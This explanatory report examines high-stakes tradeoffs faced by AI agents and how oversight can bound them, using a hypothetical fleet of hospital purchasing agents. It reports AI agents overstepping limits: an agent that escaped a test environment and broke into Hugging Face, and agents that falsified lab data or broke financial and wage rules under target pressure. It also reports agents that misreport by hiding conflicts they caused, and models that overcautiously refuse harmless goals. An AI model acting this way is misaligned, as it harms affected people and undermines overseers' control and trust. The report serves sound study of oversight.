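# High-stakes tradeoffs in complex autonomous systems, and how oversight can bound them

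## What a high-stakes tradeoff is, and who can decide it

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars and chemical plant controllers are examples. A newer kind is the AI agent, which is built on a language model and acts through software tools such as a web browser, a database or a company's ordering system. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and buy supplies, and some of that work includes decisions that a person in the same job would hesitate over. Whoever runs such a system has to settle which of those decisions it may make alone and what happens to the rest.

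In a hypothetical case, a company buys supplies for hospitals and leaves most of the ordering to AI agents. One hospital has two days' stock of a valve that its ventilators need, and the usual supplier has just cancelled the next delivery. Another manufacturer can ship a valve of the same dimensions tomorrow, but nobody has tested it in this model of ventilator. The agent can order the substitute and risk it failing on a patient, or hold off and risk ventilators standing idle when patients need them after the stock runs out.

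This is a high-stakes tradeoff, meaning that every option gives up something important and a wrong choice causes severe or lasting harm. A patient could die either way. The company can cancel the order free of charge until the valve ships, so the reversal window, the time within which someone can undo an action without growing cost, is about a day. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, singles out contracts and sales as hard to reverse because they create later obligations. The agent's instructions presumably told it to keep hospitals stocked and to buy only safe parts, goals that conflict here but not on most days. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues more generally that agents' goals are often vague or conflicting, which forces agents to make tradeoffs where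 older software would follow a fixed procedure.

A high-stakes tradeoff differs from a plain error, which has a right answer. If the agent orders 10,000 boxes of gloves when the hospital asked for 1,000, the harm may be large, but a program can find the mistake by comparing the order with the request. No such check exists for the valve decision, because two competent buyers could look at the same facts and disagree. A high-stakes tradeoff also differs from a routine one, such as choosing between two approved glove suppliers when one is cheaper and the other is faster. Either choice is acceptable, and next week's order can go to the other supplier.

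Stakes can also be high without any conflict of goods. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on digital tasks that resist automation, gives the example of a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. The paper draws on the economists Dixit and Pindyck, who showed in 1994 that an irreversible commitment with an uncertain outcome resembles a financial option, in that whoever commits gives up the value of waiting to learn more. In an invented example, a company is considering a valve that has an 80% chance of working and scores +100 if it works and −300 if it fails. Ordering today is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average, which is better than not ordering at all. If a test could show for certain whether the valve works, the company would buy only a good one, and waiting would be worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 on average, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting is therefore better whenever that loss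 is less than 60 points.

*Metis AI* treats this as a basic contradiction in software that maximises expected utility. That seems too strong, since the case for waiting is itself an expected-value calculation that includes waiting as an option. The harder problem for the hospital is that Dixit and Pindyck's argument assumes the decision-maker is free to choose when to act. If the test takes a week and supplies run out in two days, the loss from delay could easily exceed 60. Foster's advice that an uncertain agent should prefer reversible actions has the same problem, because a patient cannot get back the time spent without a ventilator.

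### A fleet of purchasing agents

Suppose, for illustration, that the company has 50 such agents, each making 200 purchasing decisions a day, for a total of 10,000. If 1% of these are high-stakes tradeoffs, the agents face 100 a day. The other 9,900 decisions concern gloves, printer paper and delivery slots.

The number of decisions, the share that are high-stakes and the harm each one can do may each grow without the others. Adding 50 agents that do the same work doubles the daily decisions from 10,000 to 20,000, so high-stakes tradeoffs rise from 100 to 200 while their share stays at 1%. Letting the existing agents buy implants and drugs might leave the total at 10,000 but raise the share to 2%, which also makes 200. Letting one agent sign a contract for 40 hospitals may change neither the total nor the share, but a bad valve could then do up to 40 times the harm. Someone who predicts that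 agents will face "more high-stakes decisions" could mean any of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A system's scope is the range of tasks, tools and people that its actions can affect. Its complexity is the number of parts and goals in it and the ways they affect one another. In IMDA's list of risk factors, scope raises the severity of a failure and complexity raises its likelihood. For example, an agent can damage a database only if it can write to it, and several agents that hand work to one another behave less predictably than one agent following a fixed sequence.

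Neither property is the same as the freedom to act alone. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) contrast an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision with an agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. They treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. Foster similarly distinguishes capability from authority, since an agent may be able to spend money without having permission to spend it on every goal. Delegation means giving an agent permission to decide without asking, usually within limits.

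### Four ways to place a decision

The company can settle a decision in advance by writing a rule, for instance that no agent may order an untested part for equipment that keeps patients alive. IMDA advises building such rules into the tools, since an agent may ignore or lose track of a written instruction but cannot place an order that the ordering system refuses. A rule can also set a cumulative limit on the effect of many actions, such as the number of hospitals that may receive the same untested part in a month. People can inspect and test rules beforehand, but as Foster observes, a plan that an agent composes while it works does not exist yet when the testing takes place. The drawback of a rule is that whoever wrote it had not seen the case. A flat ban on untested parts leaves the shortage in place every time, even when the substitute would almost certainly have worked.

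Letting the agent decide requires no human attention and causes no delay, and there seems to be little reason to do anything else for most of the 9,900 ordinary purchases. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose giving AI full authority over low-risk work such as data entry, requiring human supervision of its proposals at moderate risk, and keeping high-risk decisions for people. But their scheme sorts by type of task, and ordering valves is an ordinary task until the supplier cancels. A person or program then has to notice that this order has become a different sort of decision.

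Escalation means passing a decision from the system to a reviewer with more authority before the system acts. The reviewer may be a person or a program, and either approves or blocks the proposed action. The escalation rate is the share of its decisions that a system escalates, and the catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer blocks. IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions, such as making payments. Read literally, that covers all 10,000 of the fleet's decisions, and almost all of the escalations would be false alarms, which are harmless actions that the system escalates or blocks. Elsewhere IMDA mentions approval only for payments above a set amount. That would reduce the number of escalations, but price is the wrong criterion here because a ventilator valve may cost less than a carton of printer paper.

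An escalation plan also needs to specify what the system does when nobody answers. IMDA recommends that systems refuse an action by default when no human supervisor is reachable. Refusal is then the fallback state, the condition a system enters when it stops or gets no answer, as when a driverless car parks itself. Not placing the order is a good fallback state for gloves, but for the valve it lets the stock run out without anyone having decided to allow that.

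The remaining option is to let the agent act and review the decision afterwards. IMDA reports that Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, does this for some of its own IT support tickets. The company scored each type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, go to an agent with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. Auditing every two weeks suits password resets because a mistake can still be fixed when the auditor finds it. The same audit would come too late for a valve that ships within a day, and could only improve later decisions.

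The Dayos account shows that a company can run such a scheme, but it gives no error rates, so it shows little about how safe the scheme is. It also shows that an escalation rate can be much higher than the share of decisions that are high-stakes. If the purchasing fleet used Dayos's proportions, people would handle 4,000 decisions a day, 40 times the number of high-stakes tradeoffs.

Much of the recent guidance recommends a similar arrangement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and recommends matching oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with looser approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) sets out nearly the same four placements for a bank: automatic execution of small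 reversible acts, supervision after the fact for intermediate ones, human approval above a threshold, and acts that the system may never perform. It leaves the thresholds to future work. There is much less agreement on the numerical thresholds, which a company making 10,000 decisions a day needs, than on the general arrangement.

### Levels of automation and Bainbridge's ironies

The problem of dividing decisions between people and machines is older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles, where a person on the surface could hand parts of a task to a computer and take control back. Their ten-level scale of automation runs from full human control to full computer control. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) connects that scale to the levels of driving automation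 used in the car industry, and then to the five levels that Feng and colleagues propose for AI agents. Those five levels describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the approver level, the agent escalates to the user only when it meets a risk that someone has specified beforehand. A single level per agent is too coarse for the purchasing fleet, because the same agent might reasonably have an observer for gloves and an approver for valves.

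Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who think operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. Meanwhile, the operators lose skill and working knowledge through lack of practice. They also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a person called in by an alarm has no time for this. Operators are also asked to check that the automatic system is working properly, even though the company installed it because it did the job better than they did. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

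Much of this applies to the purchasing company. A buyer who sees only the 100 hard cases no longer handles the 9,900 easy ones, and the easy ones are where buyers learn which suppliers deliver late and which hospitals overstate their needs. Other parts fit less well, because Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where an operator might have seconds or minutes, and granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. A reviewer who has until tomorrow to decide about a valve is better placed than an operator facing a runaway reactor. Bainbridge also observed that frequent alarms keep operators in practice. A hundred escalations a day, shared among a few buyers, would do that too, though reviewers tire. A system that escalated one decision a month would leave its reviewer badly out of practice.

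### Catastrophic risk

For the purchasing fleet, catastrophic risk means the chance that its decisions, singly or together, cause harm so widespread and lasting that nobody can put it right. Examples include deaths at many hospitals from the same part, or a shortage that shuts down intensive care across a region. One death from a failed valve is severe and irreversible, but it is not catastrophic in this sense. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but it has to be well above ordinary accidents, or every hospital purchase would count as a potential catastrophe.

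This is a lower bar than the existential threat that worries Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, which comes chiefly from a system that replaces the goal people gave it with one of its own. The fleet could cause a catastrophe without any purchasing agent doing that. Adewumi and colleagues also hold that autonomous weapons that merely adapt to their surroundings would pose an existential threat without responsible human oversight, so on their account the danger depends on what a system controls as well as on how freely it sets its goals.

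The agents' mistakes may be related, unlike a hundred separate mistakes at a hundred hospitals. If all 50 agents run on one model and read the same supplier data, they are liable to correlated errors, which are mistakes that tend to occur together because systems share a model, data or design. Every agent might buy the same bad valve in the same week. Decisions that are each acceptable may also combine to cause harm, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued of complex industrial systems in his normal accident theory. Does growth in the fleet's numbers, scope or complexity raise the risk of catastrophe, or does it only produce more ordinary mishaps? What could bound that risk, other than having a person approve all 10,000 decisions?

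## Why wider scope and more parts produce more tradeoffs

The purchasing fleet makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 100 of them, or 1%, are high-stakes tradeoffs. Agents that act more often tend to make more decisions. Better tools, extra goals and contact with other agents may raise the share that are high-stakes, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

### More actions

Nobody publishes a count of everything AI agents do, so the best evidence on volume comes from companies that build or run them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own research staff, measured agent time in eight-hour workdays. Until June 2026, the agents ran for less total time than the people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. A Russian news report on OpenAI's later figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских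 задач* (2026), gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

An AI laboratory is an extreme case. The median researcher there used $2,400 of computing a day in October at list prices, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November. Few hospital suppliers would pay that much. Growth among ordinary business customers looks slower. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests per active business user grew 1.4-fold between April and November 2026, while requests to the most capable models grew 3.5-fold. Requests are also a poor measure of actions, since one may return a paragraph of text and another may set off hundreds of tool calls. In software, Anthropic, which makes the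 Claude models, reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025.

### Longer tasks

While an agent that reorders gloves makes one decision, an agent that keeps an intensive care unit supplied for a year makes thousands, some of which arise only because of its earlier actions. If it signs with one valve maker in March and a safer valve appears in August, it has to decide whether to break the contract. Nobody could have listed that decision when assigning the task. A longer task could therefore raise the share of high-stakes tradeoffs as well as the number of decisions.

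One long task can contain many actions. In July 2026, an agent in an OpenAI security test escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, puts the intrusion at roughly 17,600 actions over several days, with no person directing each step.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task agents can manage. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For each model, METR then fits a curve that gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which it should succeed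 half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than running time, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A set of 1,000 one-hour purchases is not a 1,000-hour task, because METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test suite had few very long tasks and the model had solved most of what was there. METR has since warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue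 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the update as adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, and gives a doubling time of four months for the original trend.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any individual horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

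Agents' task horizons are shorter on real work than on benchmarks. From March to October 2026, OpenAI's agents went from completing 23% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks unaided to completing 46%, and from 13% to 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data. This estimate is consistent with 46% success on tasks of several hours. In the formula above, if b is one half, the 80% horizon is a sixteenth of the 50% horizon, and a sixteenth of three hours is 11 minutes. A company that wants reliable work from its agents can therefore only give them much shorter tasks than the headline horizons suggest.

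People also let agents run for much less time than the horizons might suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suspects that users' trust and ambition matter as well as model capability.

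None of this measures tradeoffs. METR designed its standard tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, which excludes most decisions where competent people would disagree. The open-ended tasks in the November update come closer to including such decisions, and models did worse on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The time horizons show that companies can delegate longer stretches of work. It is reasonable to infer, from what longer work is like, that it contains more high-stakes tradeoffs.

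### More powerful tools

A tradeoff needs at least two options, and tools supply them. If the purchasing agent can order only from a catalogue of approved parts, a cancelled valve delivery leaves it with a shortage and nothing to decide. Once it can use a web browser, it can also find and buy the untested valve.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest study of such tools. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 using the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen experts each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the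 model 81% of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. They make up only 36% of the tools that developers published, so developers download them more often than other tools. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Tools have also become easier to make. The share of new tool packages with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

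"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could match to 42,498 of the tools. A download shows that someone installed a package, but not whether or how often an agent called the tools in it. Download counts also exclude connectors that chatbot companies build into their own products. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out, and software tools account for 90% of downloads.

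Stein scored stakes by having the model match each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and then to an occupation. O\*NET surveys workers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money and reputation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Stein calls scores below 50 low-stakes, 50 to 75 medium and above 75 high. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception.

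This method scores tools by occupation, so the purchasing fleet's ordering tool would get the score for buyers in general, whether the agent uses it to order gloves or a ventilator valve. The matching is also rough, since human experts agreed with the model on 78% of the broadest task categories and Stein considers the finer ones less reliable. The study is good evidence that developers are giving agents more ways to change things, but it can't show how many of the resulting decisions are high-stakes.

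Anthropic's study looked more directly at actions by sampling 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and having Claude judge each one from its context. Of these calls, about 0.8% appeared irreversible, about 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

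At 0.8%, the fleet's 10,000 daily decisions would include 80 irreversible ones. That is close to the 100 high-stakes tradeoffs assumed in the example, but only by coincidence. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which rarely puts lives at risk, whereas the company can cancel the valve order until it ships. Anthropic also had to judge each call in isolation, so it could not detect a series of individually harmless steps that together had serious effects, and it could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. The 0.8% covers only late 2025 to early 2026, so it doesn't show whether the share is rising or falling.

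### More goals and affected parties

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, observes that hard cases tend to arise when a rule competes with the task. In an example from scientific computing, an agent has to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. It could damp the numerical instability, accept less precise results or switch off the check that reports the problem. Each option might let the run finish but hide a real fault in the physics. The agent faces a tradeoff only because it has two goals, to finish the run and to avoid concealing faults.

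The number of pairs of goals that could conflict grows faster than the number of goals, because k goals form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose the purchasing agents have five goals: keep hospitals stocked, buy safe parts, stay within budget, honour contracts and treat hospitals fairly. That makes 10 pairs. If the company adds five more goals, such as cutting emissions and keeping accurate records, there are 45 pairs.

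The number of pairs is only an upper bound on how many conflict. Two goals conflict when the available options force the agent to give up some of one to get more of the other. Many pairs never conflict, and accurate records and lower emissions probably don't. If 4 of the original 10 pairs ever conflict and only 2 of the 35 new ones do, the number of conflicting pairs rises from 4 to 6, while the total number of pairs rises from 10 to 45. The formula also doesn't measure how often a conflict comes up or how much is at stake. A single pair, keeping hospitals stocked and buying safe parts, might account for most of the fleet's 100 tradeoffs a day.

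The bound applies only to conflicts between two goals. The company may be able to get a valve that is any two of cheap, safe and quick to arrive, but not all three. Counting every group of two or more goals gives 2^k − k − 1 possible conflicts, which is 26 for five goals and 1,013 for ten, though most of those will never matter either.

The same is true of affected parties. Forty hospitals make 780 pairs, but two hospitals compete only when both need the same scarce part at the same time. No study cited here measures how often conflicts arise as an agent takes on more goals or affects more parties.

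The closest evidence is how often agents stop to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. This suggests that complex work contains more choices. But Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and choosing between two ways to write a program is usually a routine tradeoff.

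In the sample of tool calls, people appeared to be involved in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones. Experienced Claude Code users also let the agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They interrupt it more often, though, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible for software, where a user can run the program to see whether it works, but a buyer can't test a ventilator valve that way.

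### More interacting agents

The fleet's 50 agents make 1,225 pairs. In most pairs, the two agents have nothing to do with each other. The pairs that matter are those in which the agents share a supplier, a budget or a database, or hand work to one another. An OpenAI researcher who goes from 4 agents to 16 increases the number of possible pairs from 6 to 120.

Interaction between agents can create tradeoffs that no single agent faces. Suppose a supplier has 30 valves left and two hospitals each need 30. One hospital's agent orders all of them a minute before the other's agent tries, so the second hospital gets none. Neither agent had a hard decision to make, because each was buying an approved part for its own hospital, but the company has in effect chosen between the two hospitals. Several agents can similarly breach a spending cap together even though each stays within it. A count of the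 high-stakes tradeoffs that individual agents face, such as the fleet's 100 a day, omits the tradeoffs that arise only from their combined actions.

It is unknown how common this is in practice. Stein describes possible cases, such as many financial agents withdrawing money at once and causing a bank run, but considered such risks mostly theoretical as of March 2026.

### When growth adds fewer tradeoffs, or none

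The measurements show agents running for longer and handling longer tasks, and developers downloading more tools that change things. None of them counts high-stakes tradeoffs, so the claim that these tradeoffs are becoming more numerous assumes that the share of agent activity involving them isn't falling fast enough to offset the growth in activity.

Suppose the purchasing fleet's workload grows 100-fold, to 1,000,000 decisions a day, because the company hands over small jobs such as restocking ward cupboards and chasing invoices. The share of high-stakes tradeoffs falls from 1% to 0.1%, but their daily number rises from 100 to 1,000. If the company reported only the share, the result would look like a 90% improvement.

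The count can stay at 100 as scope grows, but only if none of the 990,000 additional decisions is high-stakes, which would cut the share 100-fold, to 0.01%. If even one in about every 1,100 new decisions is a high-stakes tradeoff, the total rises to 1,000.

It is hard to say whether the share of high-stakes actions is rising or falling. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields with higher stakes, which would push the share up. Cheap agents also encourage trivial uses, which would push it down. Repeating the 0.8% measurement of irreversible actions each year would help show the trend, though irreversibility is only a rough guide to stakes.

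Rules can also lower the share by settling a class of tradeoffs in advance. Suppose 90 of the fleet's 100 daily tradeoffs are about substitute parts. The company's engineers could test the likely substitutes and publish a list of which part may replace which. That would leave 10 tradeoffs a day, and the same list would work for 5,000 agents as well as for 50. The engineers would still have to weigh a part's risks against those of a shortage, but they could do it once, using test results. But a bad entry would affect every order that relied on it, and drugs or implants would need their own lists. If the fleet's decisions then increased tenfold and the remaining share held steady, there would again be 100 tradeoffs a day.

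A strict ranking of goals would go further, since one ordered list of ten goals settles which goal takes priority in all 45 pairs. But if safety always outranks cost, the agents must spend any amount for the slightest improvement in safety. The ranking also doesn't help with the untested valve, because patients' safety is a reason both for and against ordering it.

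## How AI agents choose when a goal conflicts with safety

When no rule settles a tradeoff in advance, an agent has to decide using whatever the company has given it. A purchasing agent has instructions, such as keeping hospitals stocked, and constraints, such as buying only tested parts. It usually also has a success measure, such as the share of orders that arrive within two days. People often add pressure without intending to, as when a hospital manager writes that operations will stop on Thursday, or the company raises the delivery target from 95% to 99%. The instructions seldom specify how much delay is worth accepting for how much safety. If the success measure counts late orders but not risky ones, it favors speed over safety, which is probably not the tradeoff the company would have chosen.

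When a goal conflicts with safety, an agent can fail in two ways. It can accept serious harm to reach the goal, for instance by ordering an untested valve when a tested one would have arrived a day late and the hospital had two days' stock. Or it can give up the goal to avoid a trivial harm, for instance by refusing to order gloves because the cartons might arrive dented. Many tests detect only one of these failures. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) notes that general agent benchmarks count a task as a success if the agent reaches the goal, whatever it did on the way. Safety benchmarks tend to miss the second failure. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 60% of the core set of benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour, so a model that refused every request would look perfectly safe on them.

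### Choosing between two options

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests for both failures. In each of its 2,440 short scenarios, written mostly with the help of language models, an AI manager must pick one of two options. In 1,428 scenarios, the option that meets the manager's goal harms people, as when a farm reaches its yield target by a method that injures some of its workers. The other 1,012 are controls, in which the option that meets the goal damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. The scenarios add pressure: the harm is small and hard to trace, competitors already accept it, and the company may shut the AI down if it misses its target.

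Harm avoidance, H, is the share of human-harm scenarios in which the model picks the safe option. Pragmatism, P, is the share of control scenarios in which it picks the option that meets the goal. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 2HP/(H + P), which is low when either is low. Five of the models Simhi and colleagues tested appear below, with a coin toss for comparison.

| | Harm avoidance | Pragmatism | Overall score |
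|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7% | 98% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87% | 44% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50 |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave up its goal in 87% of the control scenarios to protect objects of little value, so it scores far below random choice. A company buying ventilator valves might still prefer it to GPT-4o. The score is a harmonic mean, which treats the two failures as equally bad. For most real work they aren't, so the two separate percentages are more useful.

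The models that chose harm seemed to recognise it. Simhi and colleagues also had them rate which option in each scenario was more harmful to people, and their average ratings were similar to human annotators'. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rated the goal-reaching options as more harmful than people did, yet chose them 93% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest ratings of all and avoided the harm most often. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm but prioritise wrongly.

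The ratings support the claim about recognition better than the claim about priorities. The annotators judged which option was more harmful, not which one a manager should pick, so there is no human score to compare with the models' choices. Some human managers would presumably accept a few minor injuries for a large gain. It looks worse for the models that their choices changed so easily. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction that nothing mattered except the goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro's harm avoidance fell from 56% to under 1%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 90%. The instruction does change the task, but an impatient employer might write something similar.

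These models have all been superseded. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, used a tighter design and found a similar gap between judging and acting in six other models, most of them newer. They wrote 300 pairs of cases that were identical except for one fact, such as whether a policy allowed or prohibited an upload. In one version of the test, the model judged whether to allow or block the action, and in another it chose what to do next. As a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked under 1% of the safe actions but only 53% of the unsafe ones, so its recognition of unsafe actions was far from complete. When choosing for itself, it took the action in 100% of the safe cases and 89% of the unsafe ones. In all six models, the safety fact affected choices less than judgements, but the size of this gap varied widely.

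### Pressure from a target

Real agents rarely face a choice between two clear options. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on whole tasks on a simulated workplace computer. Each task allows up to 50 steps and comes with rules and a target that gives the agent an incentive to break them. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial has to invite 50 eligible patients, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify, because the other 25 have a laboratory result just above the cut-off. MiniMax-M2.7, a Chinese model from 2026, decided without evidence that those results were data-entry errors and overwrote them.

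Each scenario has two versions. In the mandated version, the user insists on an outcome, for example that the agent must ensure 50 invitations. In the incentivised version, the user says only that a good result would help. Four language models judged each run, and a run counted as a violation if their median score indicated deliberate misconduct. Across 12 models, mostly from 2026, the violation rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok 4.20. The rate was 21% for GPT-5.5 and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 is encouraging, but with only 40 scenarios, its 95% confidence interval extends to about 9% of scenarios.

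Direct orders mattered less than one might expect. Of the 189 pairs of runs with a violation in at least one version, 139 had a violation in the incentivised version. Li and colleagues label the 30 pairs in which only the incentivised run went wrong "proactive deception". That is a strong conclusion to draw from one run of each version, because a small change in wording could easily cause the difference. Context also had a large effect. The models manipulated data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in under 5% when preparing a grant renewal, although the work was nearly the same.

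Newer models were not reliably better. The rate rose from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40% to 63% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. It fell in five other model families, but none of those drops was large enough to rule out chance. A company that tests its purchasing agents on one model would have to repeat the test before switching to a newer one.

The choice of whether to overwrite laboratory results has a right answer, which is to report that only 30 patients qualify, so it is not a high-stakes tradeoff in the sense used here. The benchmark measures whether an agent respects a ranking of goals that people have already made. An agent that fails can hardly be trusted with the ventilator valve, and even one that passes may decide badly there, because nobody has ranked the goals in that case.

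Research on economic tasks gives similar results. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduced EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which agents do tasks such as managing portfolios, setting wages and giving financial advice. Eight models broke a rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. These rates exclude cases where the agent did nothing, which the paper reports separately, so a low rate doesn't show that an agent was useful.

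One of their rules limits how much of a portfolio may go into a risky asset. No model broke the limit when the user openly asked it to, but two models broke it in more than 90% of cases when the agent only had a return target to meet. This is probably because a request to break a rule resembles the harmful requests that developers train models to refuse, and an ambitious target doesn't. For the purchasing fleet, a test in which someone asks the agent to buy unsafe parts could miss the more likely failure, in which the agent buys them to meet a target.

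Ling and colleagues also ran agents that could remember earlier periods for 30 periods, raising the target every ten. In a matched control, the target never changed. All eight models kept to the portfolio limit for the first ten periods. The target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate went up to 87.5%, while it stayed at 0% in the controls. GPT-5.4 had broken the rules in only 0.3% of the standalone portfolio cases, but it broke the limit in all of the last 20 periods.

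The same model behaved quite differently when setting wages. By the final ten periods, the target implied a wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never paid less than the minimum. Qwen3-Max always paid less, and four other models did in roughly half to two thirds of cases. The comparison with the controls shows that the target caused the violations. But the target rose in steps, and a slower rise might have produced a slower change, so the results don't establish that agents always start breaking rules suddenly. If the purchasing agents behaved well for a month at a 95% delivery target, that would be weak evidence of what they would do at 99%.

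An agent's goal can also conflict with someone else's work. *ClashBench* (2026) consists of 268 cases in which an agent needs a computing resource that another task is already using. In 44.5% of runs across 17 models, the agent finished its own task and caused the other one to fail. Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone made this less common but did not eliminate it. In about a third of the runs where the agent succeeded but broke another task, its final message mentioned neither the conflict nor how the agent had resolved it. Similarly, a purchasing agent might take valves reserved for another hospital and report only that its order went through. The omission might not be deliberate, but the company would have to find out some other way in time to cancel the order within the reversal window.

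### Simulated nuclear crises

In a military crisis, backing down and escalating can both have terrible consequences, and experts disagree about which is better. Simulated crises are therefore closer to real high-stakes tradeoffs than tests that plant a rule to see whether an agent will break it, though they are very different from a task like buying hospital supplies.

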